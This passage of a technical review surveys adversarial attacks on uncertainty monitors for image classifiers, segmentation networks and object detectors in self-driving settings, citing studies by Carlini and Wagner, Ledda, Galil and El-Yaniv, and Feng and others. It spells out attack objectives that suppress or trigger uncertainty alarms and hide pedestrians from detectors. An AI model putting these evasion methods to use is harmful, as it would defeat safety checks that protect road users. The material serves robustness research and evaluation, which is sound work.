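If every one of many sampled networks assigns an image to the target class, the next randomly drawn network very probably will too. The passes then agree, so the variance is low even though the attacker did not optimize for it. This attack fooled the network and the detector together in 98% of cases. If a single dissenting pass triggers the detector, an image must fool about 99.9% of all possible draws to avoid detection over 30 fresh passes 98% of the time.

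Such an image needs a larger change. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 3.68. Spread evenly over a digit image whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, this would change each pixel by about 13% of the range instead of 7%. Carlini and Wagner judged the larger distortion close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but this is only about 2% per colour value when spread evenly, and the change remained invisible.

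The attack also worked without access to the target network. When Carlini and Wagner built it on a surrogate model for MNIST, it succeeded against the target in 90% of cases, and in 98% after they raised the distortion by another 15%, to 4.23. They see this as a partial success for the defence, because an attacker who knows everything about the network except the random draws has to work almost as hard as one who has never seen its weights.

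For this reason they called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they studied that was "not completely broken". They based this judgement on how much distortion the attack needed, since it nearly always succeeded. Dropout therefore offers some protection against an attacker who must keep the change invisible. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign doesn't need to hide it, so the difference between dropout and a completely broken defence matters less in that case.

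### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal offer an explanation of why such images exist. They trained a second network to compress MNIST digits into two numbers and to rebuild a digit from any such pair. They then plotted the pairs on a flat map and coloured each point by the dropout network's uncertainty about the image rebuilt from it. The map looked sensible near the training data. The "holes" lay farther out, and the dropout network confidently classified one shape that resembled no digit as a "2".

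Dropout stays near one solution because its training method heavily penalises including implausible networks and only lightly penalises leaving out plausible ones. An optimiser that searches for confident errors can find inputs where the omitted networks would have predicted something else.

Their experiment on photographs of cats and dogs is weaker evidence that mutual information can detect attacks than it first appeared. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors in the code. Statistics from the whole test batch leaked into the network, the comparison images with random noise were cropped incorrectly, and the softmax function was applied twice. Once these errors were corrected, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The map of holes does not depend on this experiment.

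### Making low uncertainty a condition

The summed margin loss lowers uncertainty indirectly. Another approach, from researchers who had at first been more hopeful about uncertainty as a defence, explicitly counts an attack as successful only if uncertainty is low. In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues had found that simple thresholds on the uncertainty of models called Gaussian processes rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A Gaussian process's uncertainty at a new point measures how much the smooth functions that fit the training data differ there.

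A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, aimed an attack at the uncertainty itself. Their high-confidence, low-uncertainty attack looks for the smallest change δ that meets two conditions:

- the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is above 0.95;
- the uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at the original image x.

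Under the second condition, the attacked image's uncertainty score is no higher than the original's, so any monitor that accepts the original will also accept the attacked image, whatever its alarm threshold. The attacker does not need to know the threshold or probe for it.

Grosse and colleagues ran the attack on a Gaussian process because its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, whereas a neural network's is too jagged to optimise easily. They tested five two-way tasks, such as telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, and succeeded every time, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. Adding the condition on uncertainty increased the average perturbation per feature only from 0.029 to 0.030 for the 3s and 8s, and did not measurably increase it on one other digit task.

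They then tested the same images on a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of one fixed value. On images from a standard attack on an ordinary network, the Bayesian network's uncertainty was usually high when it was wrong. On the high-confidence, low-uncertainty images, its uncertainty was often low even when it was wrong. The Gaussian process therefore worked as a surrogate for attacking the uncertainty as well as the label. However, the tasks were very small, with 750 training examples for the surrogate. The results also show only shifts in the distribution of uncertainty, not how often an attack caused an error while keeping uncertainty below a fixed threshold.

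### Tests on Bayesian networks

Monte Carlo dropout is a quick, rough approximation to a Bayesian neural network, so a better approximation might have fewer gaps. Feng and colleagues tested this with four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers regard as the gold standard. This method is practical only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand weights, far fewer than a vehicle's perception network has.

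Their adaptive attack pushes the image away from the network's predicted label for 40 steps, then lowers the predictive entropy for another 40 while staying within the perturbation budget around the original image. At every step, it averages the network's predictions over ten random draws of the weights before computing the gradient. In their trials, this sequence worked better than using all 80 steps to push away from the label or optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives.

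To score a detector, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the attack always fools the classifier, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that assigns less uncertainty to every attacked image than to any unattacked one scores 12.5%. Fashion-MNIST, in the table below, is a set of small pictures of clothing. Function-space variational inference is a newer approximation with particularly good uncertainty estimates on unattacked data.

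| Method and images | One-step attack | 40 steps against the label | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 87% | 63% | 60% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Fashion-MNIST | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MNIST | 83% | 25% | 27% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 23% | 20% |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 21% | 20% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking the label alone made the networks more certain about most attacked images than about unattacked ones. An uncertainty threshold strict enough to catch these attacks would also reject most unattacked images. The second stage added only a few points, and it slightly weakened the attack for dropout on MNIST. The detectors did look useful against the one-step attack, which explains why earlier studies that relied on it reached optimistic conclusions.

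In Feng and colleagues' results, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above the random score on MNIST even under the two-stage attack, so its uncertainty still carried some information there, although they conclude that all the methods failed. On the slightly harder clothing images it fell below the random score, and no one can yet run it on a network of realistic size.

Retesting also undermined claims that Bayesian networks resist misclassification itself. Earlier work had reported that two kinds of Bayesian network kept 97.0% and 93.8% accuracy on MNIST under a multi-step attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests and measured 2.19% and 0.07%. The earlier code had averaged the gradients of many sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction, and very large raw outputs had caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. The code had also applied softmax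 twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, so the attack works on a flattened version of the network's real output. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) accept that Bayesian methods are not robust by default. They add that these methods give attackers more targets, since an attack can distort the whole predicted distribution without changing the top label.

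Prior Networks have resisted adaptive attacks for longer. A Prior Network is trained to output a distribution over possible class probabilities in a single pass, so a monitor can compute mutual information without running several networks. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) reported that even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector found success "highly challenging". *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) reported that adaptive attacks on ordinary networks, and on networks trained with adversarial examples, changed the label to the second most likely class and reduced detection to chance. Prior Networks trained with adversarial examples took far more steps to beat, although the gain was more modest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The extra steps offer little protection when the attacker can prepare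 the image in advance. Attacks built on a separately trained copy failed entirely, whereas Carlini and Wagner achieved 90% success with such attacks against dropout.

### What each extra ensemble member costs the attacker

The attack on dropout applies directly to deep ensembles. The attacker replaces the K random versions of one network with the M separately trained members and sums their margin losses. Ensembles are easier to attack in one respect, because their members are fixed. An attacker who knows the ensemble can test the attack on every network that contributes to the prediction, whereas an attack on dropout has to work on random draws that were not used to create it.

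An attack on an ensemble has to fool the members individually, because a wrong averaged prediction can still come with high variance. If three members give the wrong class probabilities of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the ensemble reports the wrong class, but the variance is 0.18 and the monitor raises an alarm. The margin loss prevents this by limiting the lead counted for each member to κ. Without the limit, an image with leads of 20 on two members and a deficit of 3 on the third would have a total loss of −37, which is lower, and so better for the attack, than the −15 for an image with a lead of 5 on all three. With κ set to 5, the first image scores only −7, while the second still scores −15. Once the lead on a member reaches κ, that member stops contributing to the gradient, and the remaining steps work on the members that still give the right answer.

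Each added member also adds a constraint, and the attacker may need more distortion to satisfy them all. A simplified calculation shows how much. Assume that each member's margin changes linearly with the image, that all members start with the same margin and are equally sensitive, and that the gradients of any two members have a cosine similarity of ρ. When ρ is 1, the change that best fools one member also best fools the other. When it is 0, that change has no effect on the other. Fooling all M members then requires

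√( M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) )

times the distortion that fools one.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Every member added to an ensemble helps if the members share no weakness. But if they share even a moderate one, most of the benefit comes from the first few members, and going from five to twenty makes an attack only slightly harder. Making the members less alike would help more than adding similar ones.

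These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict a particular system's resistance, because real networks are not linear and none of the experiments above varied the number of separately trained members. The closest measured results are for dropout, where distortion increased by a factor of 1.8 on MNIST and about 5 on CIFAR-10. Neither factor gives a reliable estimate for an ensemble, because the two differ so much and because the many networks that dropout draws from share most of their weights. The ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy had been trained specifically to make its members differ, but that test counted wrong labels and did not require the members to agree on them.

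The computation an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of ensemble members. An attack of 250 steps on five networks needs 1,250 gradient calculations instead of 250, but the attacker can take as long as necessary to run them before going near the vehicle. The vehicle has to run all five networks on every frame, which means 50 network runs a second at ten frames a second. Choosing the members at random for each frame, as some defences for object detectors do, would make the ensemble partly unpredictable to the attacker, as dropout is, but an attack on the summed loss already accounts for random draws by sampling them.

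## Attacks that change the uncertainty and leave the prediction alone

An attacker can get a vehicle to act on a wrong output by suppressing the uncertainty warning and waiting for the network to make a mistake, as perception networks already do in fog, in glare and on unfamiliar objects. If a network misreads 10% of road signs in thick fog and the monitor flags 90% of those errors, the vehicle acts on a misread sign in 1% of cases. An attack that keeps the monitor from flagging any errors raises this to 10%. It can't raise the rate further because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so this kind of attack is most dangerous where the network already makes many mistakes.

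Ledda and colleagues call an attack that lowers the uncertainty score an overconfidence attack, and one that raises it an underconfidence attack. Both look for a change δ within the perturbation budget that minimises

γ · U(x + δ)

where γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence attack. An underconfidence attack makes the monitor reject good predictions, so the machine may brake or stop for no reason. The objective contains only the score, so the attacker does not need to know the correct label. The image also doesn't have to cross the boundary into another class, which usually makes a smaller change sufficient.

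### Reversing the order of confidence

The first attack of this kind came from Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) makes a classifier less sure of its correct predictions and surer of its wrong ones. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class and keep only its sign for each pixel.
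2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε against the gradient, which brings the image closer to the decision boundary. If the prediction is wrong, move every pixel by ε along the gradient, away from the boundary.
3. Check the label. If it has changed, halve ε and repeat step 2.
4. If the label still changes after 15 attempts, leave the image as it was.

ACE leaves accuracy unchanged. Unlike a plain overconfidence attack, it requires the correct label, although another accurate model could supply it. An attacker with full access computes the gradient on the target network. An attacker who can only query the target computes it on an ensemble of surrogate models and needs only predicted labels from the target.

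To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv accept only the most confident share of the predictions, record the error rate among them, and average that rate over all possible shares. Ranking the images at random would give the network's overall error rate, which is between 22% and 28% for the networks below. Ranking every wrong prediction above every correct one would give e(1 − ln e), where e is the overall error rate. The table shows results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, with ε at most 1.3 brightness levels out of 255.

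| Uncertainty score and network | No attack | Query-only access | Full access | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ResNet50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| Softmax confidence, MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes, MobileNetV2 | 9.5% | 21.3% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Deep ensemble of five ResNet50 networks | 6.4% | 27.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% |

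With full access, ACE came within four percentage points of a complete reversal in every row. On another network, EfficientNetB0, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The success of query-only attacks depended on how closely the surrogate resembled the target. The surrogate for the single networks was a group of ten ResNet50 networks, which probably explains why ResNet50 was affected much more than MobileNetV2. Against the deep ensemble, a surrogate built from other architectures reached only 18.2%, so the score remained better than a random ranking.

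An attacker with full access raised the figure for ResNet50 from 7.0% to 26.9%, even when limited to changes of 0.13 brightness levels. Saving the image in whole brightness levels erases changes that small, so this result applies only to an attacker who can write directly to the network's input.

Attacking the dropout score directly often worked less well than ignoring it. In one test on MobileNetV2, the score was the variance over ten dropout passes. Attacking that variance raised the average error rate from 12.0% to 45.3%, while attacking the softmax confidence of a single pass without dropout raised it to 62.4%. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner's dropout attack succeeded only after they removed the variance from its objective. Evaluators should therefore include an attack on softmax confidence even when the monitor uses a different score.

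SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to accept or reject each prediction, did no better. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it only with full access to the network, on CIFAR-10. One version accepted 64.8% of images and misclassified 0.12% of them. ACE raised that error rate to 7.47% when it targeted the accept-or-reject output, and to 7.96% when it targeted softmax confidence. The network misclassifies 5.17% of all images, so the rate could not have exceeded 7.98%, and nearly every error was therefore among the accepted predictions.

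In these measurements, the network accepts a fixed share of images, so the cut-off moves with the attack. A vehicle's alarm threshold stays where its designers set it. Against a fixed threshold, ACE would suppress alarms on wrong outputs but also trigger them on correct ones. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that the attack doesn't raise suspicion because accuracy is unchanged, but passengers would notice the needless stops caused by false alarms. An attacker who only wanted to suppress alarms would leave correctly classified images unaltered.

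### Lowering the score on every image

Ledda and colleagues compared three ways of lowering uncertainty. P(c) is again the average probability of class c over all dropout passes or ensemble members.

- The minimum-variance attack directly minimises the variance summed over all classes, the same formula that Carlini and Wagner's version of the dropout detector uses as its score.
- The auto-target attack minimises −log P(c), where c is the most likely wrong class.
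- The stabilising attack also minimises −log P(c), but c is the class that the network already predicts.

The stabilising attack reduces disagreement because ensemble members can't differ much when their average probability for a class is close to 1. If five members give the class an average probability of 0.99, none of them can give it less than 0.95. The auto-target attack first has to move the image across a decision boundary, so uncertainty rises before it falls.

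In their main experiments, Ledda and colleagues attacked networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to between 1 and 8 brightness levels. They tested networks trained with dropout, networks given dropout only after training, and deep ensembles of five. Each attack ran for 150 steps. Against dropout, the attack averaged over 30 random draws at each step, and the researchers then used 100 passes to measure the final uncertainty.

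The stabilising attack lowered entropy and variance more than the other two attacks did, without reducing accuracy. The ensemble and the networks trained with dropout started with similar uncertainty, but at 8 levels the attacks cut the ensemble's variance to about 0.000001, while the variance of the networks trained with dropout stayed around 0.0001. Ledda and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method and that dropout tended to be the most robust.

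They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not been trained on, and attacked the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, every method rejected mostly unfamiliar images first. As the attack budget grew, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Dropout was again the most resistant to the attack.

A fourth method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), needs only one pass. It compares the network's internal description of an image with a typical point for each class, predicts the nearest class and uses the distance to that class's point as the uncertainty. Moving the description towards any class point therefore lowers the uncertainty, even when the class is wrong. Ledda and colleagues needed only ten steps to attack DUQ, with no random draws to average over.

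### Why the ensemble did worst

Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust but need more computation, though they tested only ensembles of five. Galil and El-Yaniv's results partly test this suggestion, because they ran ACE with full access against ensembles of different sizes. The table reports the same measure as before, the average error rate.

| ResNet50 networks | No attack | Limit of 0.13 levels | Limit of 1.3 levels |
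|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

When the attack was limited to tiny perturbations, an ensemble of ten networks suffered half as much damage as a single network. At a limit of 1.3 pixel levels, using ten networks made little difference, and the ensemble in the CIFAR-10 experiments faced perturbations of up to 8 levels. Adding members is therefore unlikely to close the gap with dropout.

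Randomness is a more plausible explanation. The ensemble's five members are fixed, but dropout computes the score with fresh random draws, so some disagreement remains. An evaluator could test this by using the same dropout draws for the attack and the measurement. If the gap disappeared, randomness would be the cause.

The ranking may not matter for a monitor. The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner studied raised an alarm at a variance of 0.02. A variance of 0.0001 is far below that threshold, so the detector would not raise an alarm in either case.

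### Uncertainty maps in segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and its uncertainty is a map with one value per pixel. Uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. In the segmentation experiments by Ledda and colleagues, the minimum-variance attack lowered the uncertainty overall but was less effective at these edges.

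They therefore designed an attack that removes the edges by pushing the whole image towards a single class c. It minimises

−Σ_ω log p_ω(c)

where p_ω(c) is the probability of class c at pixel ω. As the target, they recommend the class that already covers most of the image, usually the background, because fewer pixels then have to change. They tested the attack on a standard segmentation network with dropout added after training, using photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, 100 steps and a limit of 2 brightness levels. In the two examples they show, it lowered both entropy and variance across the image. When they instead pushed the image towards a wrong class, a large region changed its label but the uncertainty did not fall as far.

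This attack also changes the prediction. The easiest way to remove uncertainty at the edges is to produce a uniform background, which removes the objects too. On a road, a pedestrian would be missing from the prediction while the uncertainty map showed low uncertainty. Two example images are too few to show how often this would happen.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

For a vehicle in bad weather, the most relevant inputs are those unlike anything in the training data. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car in extreme weather. The car's network should report high uncertainty, but an attacker alters the camera images so that it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence.

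Their attack repeatedly finds the class with the highest predicted probability and takes a small step that raises that probability, staying within the perturbation budget. This is essentially the stabilising attack, applied only to unfamiliar images. No class is correct for such an image, so the attacker can choose whichever is closest. The attacker has to know which images are unfamiliar, but this is obvious in a snowstorm.

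Zeng and colleagues tested deep ensembles, DUQ and two methods that place a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. They attacked images of letters for networks trained on handwritten digits, and photographs of house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They report that the attack easily corrupted the uncertainty estimates and also fooled networks trained with adversarial examples.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a more general method for models that average over many plausible sets of weights. One version moves a single quantity, such as the predicted mean or the entropy, towards a target G. If μ(x′) is the model's value for that quantity at the altered input x′, the attack minimises

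‖μ(x′) − G‖²

The other version reshapes the model's whole predicted distribution. The attacker chooses a target distribution and minimises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predicted one. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. Both versions estimate the gradient from random samples of the model's predictions, so they also work on models too complex for an exact calculation.

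Arce and colleagues fitted a linear model to ten data points and tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction without changing its mean. Such an attack can't change the data uncertainty, so it can raise the variance only through the model uncertainty, which grows only as the input moves away from the training data. Their chosen input lay among the training points, and shifting it by one standard deviation of the inputs was not enough to quadruple the variance. With plentiful data, model uncertainty nearly disappears, so the attack can add little variance.

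On three real datasets, the target was a distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance. The divergence fell from 20.0 to 8.4 for wine quality, from 31.5 to 15.8 for building energy use and from 4.0 to 0.9 for house prices. These attacks changed the prediction as well as its uncertainty.

Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and measured its entropy on digits and on unfamiliar letters. They perturbed the images to raise the entropy on digits and lower it on letters. A Euclidean distortion of 0.5 nearly erased the difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distortion, spread evenly, changes each pixel by less than 2% of the brightness range. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, which suggests that making a vehicle stop needlessly may be easier than suppressing a warning. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each,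 so the result may not apply to a vehicle's perception network.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge did not protect the models much. In a test on the wine data, the attacker tried to raise a wine's expected market value from about 1.4 to 3. Not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73 on average, and one who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements missed it by 1.36.

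### Whether adversarial training steadies the score

Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that it also protects the uncertainty score, even though it was designed to protect the label.

Their theoretical argument considers two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability of A for a given image, and α the probability that the network assigns to it. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss

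−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

which is smallest when α = z. In adversarial training, an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β, so the loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting its derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to 0.5 than z is. For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54. Ledda and colleagues reason that an overconfidence attack must then reduce entropy by more, because it starts from a higher value. An underconfidence attack is also harder, because entropy with two classes is greatest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

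The same equations show a weakness in the argument about overconfidence. An attacker who can shift a probability by β can also raise it, from 0.77 to 0.97 in this example, which makes the network look more confident than an ordinary network that isn't under attack. A higher starting entropy is therefore not enough to protect the network. The protection depends on how small adversarial training makes β, which only experiments can determine.

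Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Fifteen classified CIFAR-10 images under a limit of 8 brightness levels, and eight classified ImageNet images under a limit of 4. For each image, they measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that their attacks could produce. They raised entropy by pushing the network towards equal probabilities for all classes, and lowered it with the stabilising attack.

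The average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model with a span of 0.15. Ledda and colleagues mark that model as unreliable because its design can hide the gradients their attacks need. On ImageNet, the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. How robust a model's labels were only loosely predicted how robust its scores were. The CIFAR-10 model with the widest span kept 64% accuracy under attack, while the one with the narrowest reliable span kept 52%. All 23 classifiers had undergone adversarial training, so the comparison does not show how much that training helped.

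In the 2025 journal version, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues added a segmentation comparison with an undefended network. On Pascal VOC, the average span was 2.64 for the undefended network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. Part of this difference may come from the networks' different architectures. The attacks could push the undefended network's uncertainty almost to zero or almost to its maximum. The uniform-class attack sometimes backfired on the adversarially trained network, raising its uncertainty when the labels did not flip, so Ledda and colleagues combined it with the stabilising attack.

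The results on unfamiliar images are less encouraging. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from new classes and attacked only the new ones. In five of the six adversarially trained models, the chance that a new image had higher entropy than a familiar one fell from about 82–84% to 64–68%. In the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Ledda and colleagues take the first five results as evidence of robustness, because the same kind of attack can completely reverse the order in undefended networks.

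The results of the same test look worse when measured by average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that concern a new image. It fell from between 0.30 and 0.39 to 0.13 or less in all six models, while random alarms would score 0.09. Average precision depends heavily on the images with the highest scores, which are the ones a monitor flags when it is allowed few false alarms. A monitor under that limit would have lost most of its value.

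This partly reconciles the positive conclusion with two earlier negative ones. Zeng and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks could still be fooled on unfamiliar inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from adversarial training against ACE, although their figures show one at small budgets. When the attacker had full access and a budget of 0.13 levels, the average error rate was 14.5% for their adversarially trained network and 29.2% for the ordinary one. At 1.3 levels, the rates were 57.0% and 55.3%. They used AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so this was not a strong test of the defence.

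Adversarial training also has a drawback for the monitor. Without an attack, 21 of the 23 classifiers were less confident than their accuracy justified. To keep the same false alarm rate, designers have to raise the entropy threshold, which gives the attacker back some of the lost advantage. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and an idealised end point of training, and that stronger attacks might succeed. They measured only entropy, because the available robust models make a single pass and so have no disagreement to measure. They did not test whether adversarial training would also steady the variance of a dropout network or a deep ensemble. Their attacks also made only small changes to every pixel, whereas a printed patch changes a few pixels by as much as the attacker likes.

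## Object detectors, segmentation and the missing score of a hidden object

A classifier outputs a prediction for every image, so a monitor always has an uncertainty score to check. A detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no box and therefore no score for that pedestrian, so an attacker who causes the miss may not need to fool the monitor too.

### Invented, misnamed and hidden objects

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks by the kind of error they cause. An attack can make the detector report an object that isn't there, usually by raising the objectness of empty candidate locations. It can make the detector misclassify a real object. Or it can hide an object by lowering the objectness of every candidate that covers it until the detector discards them all.

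When an attack makes a detector invent or mislabel an object, the output still contains a box for that object, and the box can have an uncertainty score. The attacker's task is then much the same as with a classifier. An object that is hidden entirely has no box and therefore no score. The survey also classes attacks that shrink a box as hiding attacks, and in those cases a score remains.

Objectness is also an effective target. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked YOLO detectors on two sets of traffic images. Attacks on objectness were about 45% more effective than attacks on the class or box position on one set, and about 44% more effective on the other.

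### A frame with nothing to score

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) explains that YOLO detectors multiply each candidate's objectness by its class probabilities and use the product to decide whether there is an object and what it is. An attacker can therefore hide an object by lowering either factor.

In the invented frame below, a car and a pedestrian are ahead of the vehicle. An ensemble of five detectors reports every candidate box with an average score of at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the variance of the five scores exceeds 0.05 for any reported box. In the attacked frame, the pedestrian wears a printed patch.

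| Frame and candidate | Objectness | Top class probability | Score | Variance | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked, car | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Unattacked, pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Attacked, car | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attacked, pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | No |

The patch is a weak attack on the ensemble because one detector still finds the pedestrian easily. The five scores for the pedestrian are 0.80, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, and their variance is twice the alarm threshold. But the average score is below 0.3, so the ensemble discards the candidate and the monitor never checks its variance. The highest variance among the reported boxes falls from 0.03 to 0.01, so the frame looks safer than it did without the attack.

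An attack can succeed without lowering the uncertainty, even if the attacker does not know that there is a monitor. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian in 80% of frames without disturbing the other boxes, and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% per frame. The monitor then stops the attack only when it happens to raise a false alarm, so the joint success rate is about 79%.

Some systems use uncertainty to filter boxes instead of raising an alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) describes a filter that keeps boxes with low uncertainty and removes the rest. The paper defines a missed object as one without a corresponding output, so the filter can't recover it. An attacker could also hide an object with an underconfidence attack on its correct box, because the filter would delete that box even if its objectness stayed high.

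Statistical guarantees also leave out objects that the detector misses. Conformal prediction widens a model's answer until it covers the truth with a chosen probability, provided that new data resemble the data used for calibration. To cover a whole box with 90% probability, it is enough for each of the four coordinates to have an error rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the permitted 10%. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) applied the method to boxes around signals. The predicted box covered the whole signal in 10.6% of cases before widening and, in one version, 92.1% afterwards, against a target of 90%. These percentages include only signals that the detector had found. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds a set of possible classes to the widened box, but also only for detected objects.

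An attacker also violates the assumption about the data. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) note that attacks often greatly reduce coverage, and the researchers restore the guarantee with methods that verify a network's behaviour under perturbation. Even a restored guarantee on box positions would not cover an object for which the detector produces no box.

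### What to score instead

A monitor can examine the candidates before the detector discards them. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced where two detectors lose objects in unattacked images. RetinaNet classifies all its candidates in one stage. Faster R-CNN first selects about 1,000 regions by their objectness and then classifies them. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

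In 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, the detector had placed a box well but then classified its contents as background. Miller and colleagues suggest that a warning system could flag regions where Faster R-CNN's first stage gives high objectness but the detector reports nothing. This would not catch every miss, because in 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses no selected region covered the object closely enough.

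The number of candidates makes false alarms a problem. RetinaNet has 163,206 candidates for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one candidate in a million would average 1.6 false alarms a second. With Faster R-CNN's 1,000 regions, the same rate would average one false alarm every 100 seconds. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for driving systems, limits the number of candidates by keeping only a quota of low-scoring ones, chosen by how much their objectness varies across an ensemble.

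If the monitor scores candidates, the attacker has to evade it as well. In the invented frame, a check on all candidates would have found the variance of 0.10 and raised an alarm, so the attacker would have to fool the fifth detector too. The check Miller and colleagues suggest is probably easier to evade. An attacker would have to lower the first-stage objectness as well as fool the final classifier, but both involve making the pedestrian look more like background, so they are unlikely to conflict much.

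Another option is to monitor the detector's inner layers, which are active whether or not it reports a box. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor summarises the activity in each channel of a layer with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network then processes these summaries over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and is meant to recognise frames in which the detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead.

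Yatbaz and colleagues compared the inner-layer monitor with one that used only the detector's highest confidence score and treated low confidence as a warning. They tested both on 6,019 frames from real drives, 15% of which contained a miss. Given random pairs of one frame with a miss and one without, the confidence monitor rated the frame with the miss as more likely to contain one only 44% of the time, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so there are more chances of a high score. The inner-layer monitor was right in 70% of pairs, and in 69% when its input was limited to a single frame.

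The monitor is still far from usable as an alarm. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Catching half of the misses still meant flagging 24% of the other frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as one signal among several, and they did not test it under attack. Bryniarski and colleagues' successful attack on a classifier's inner-layer detector is a reason not to assume the monitor would withstand one.

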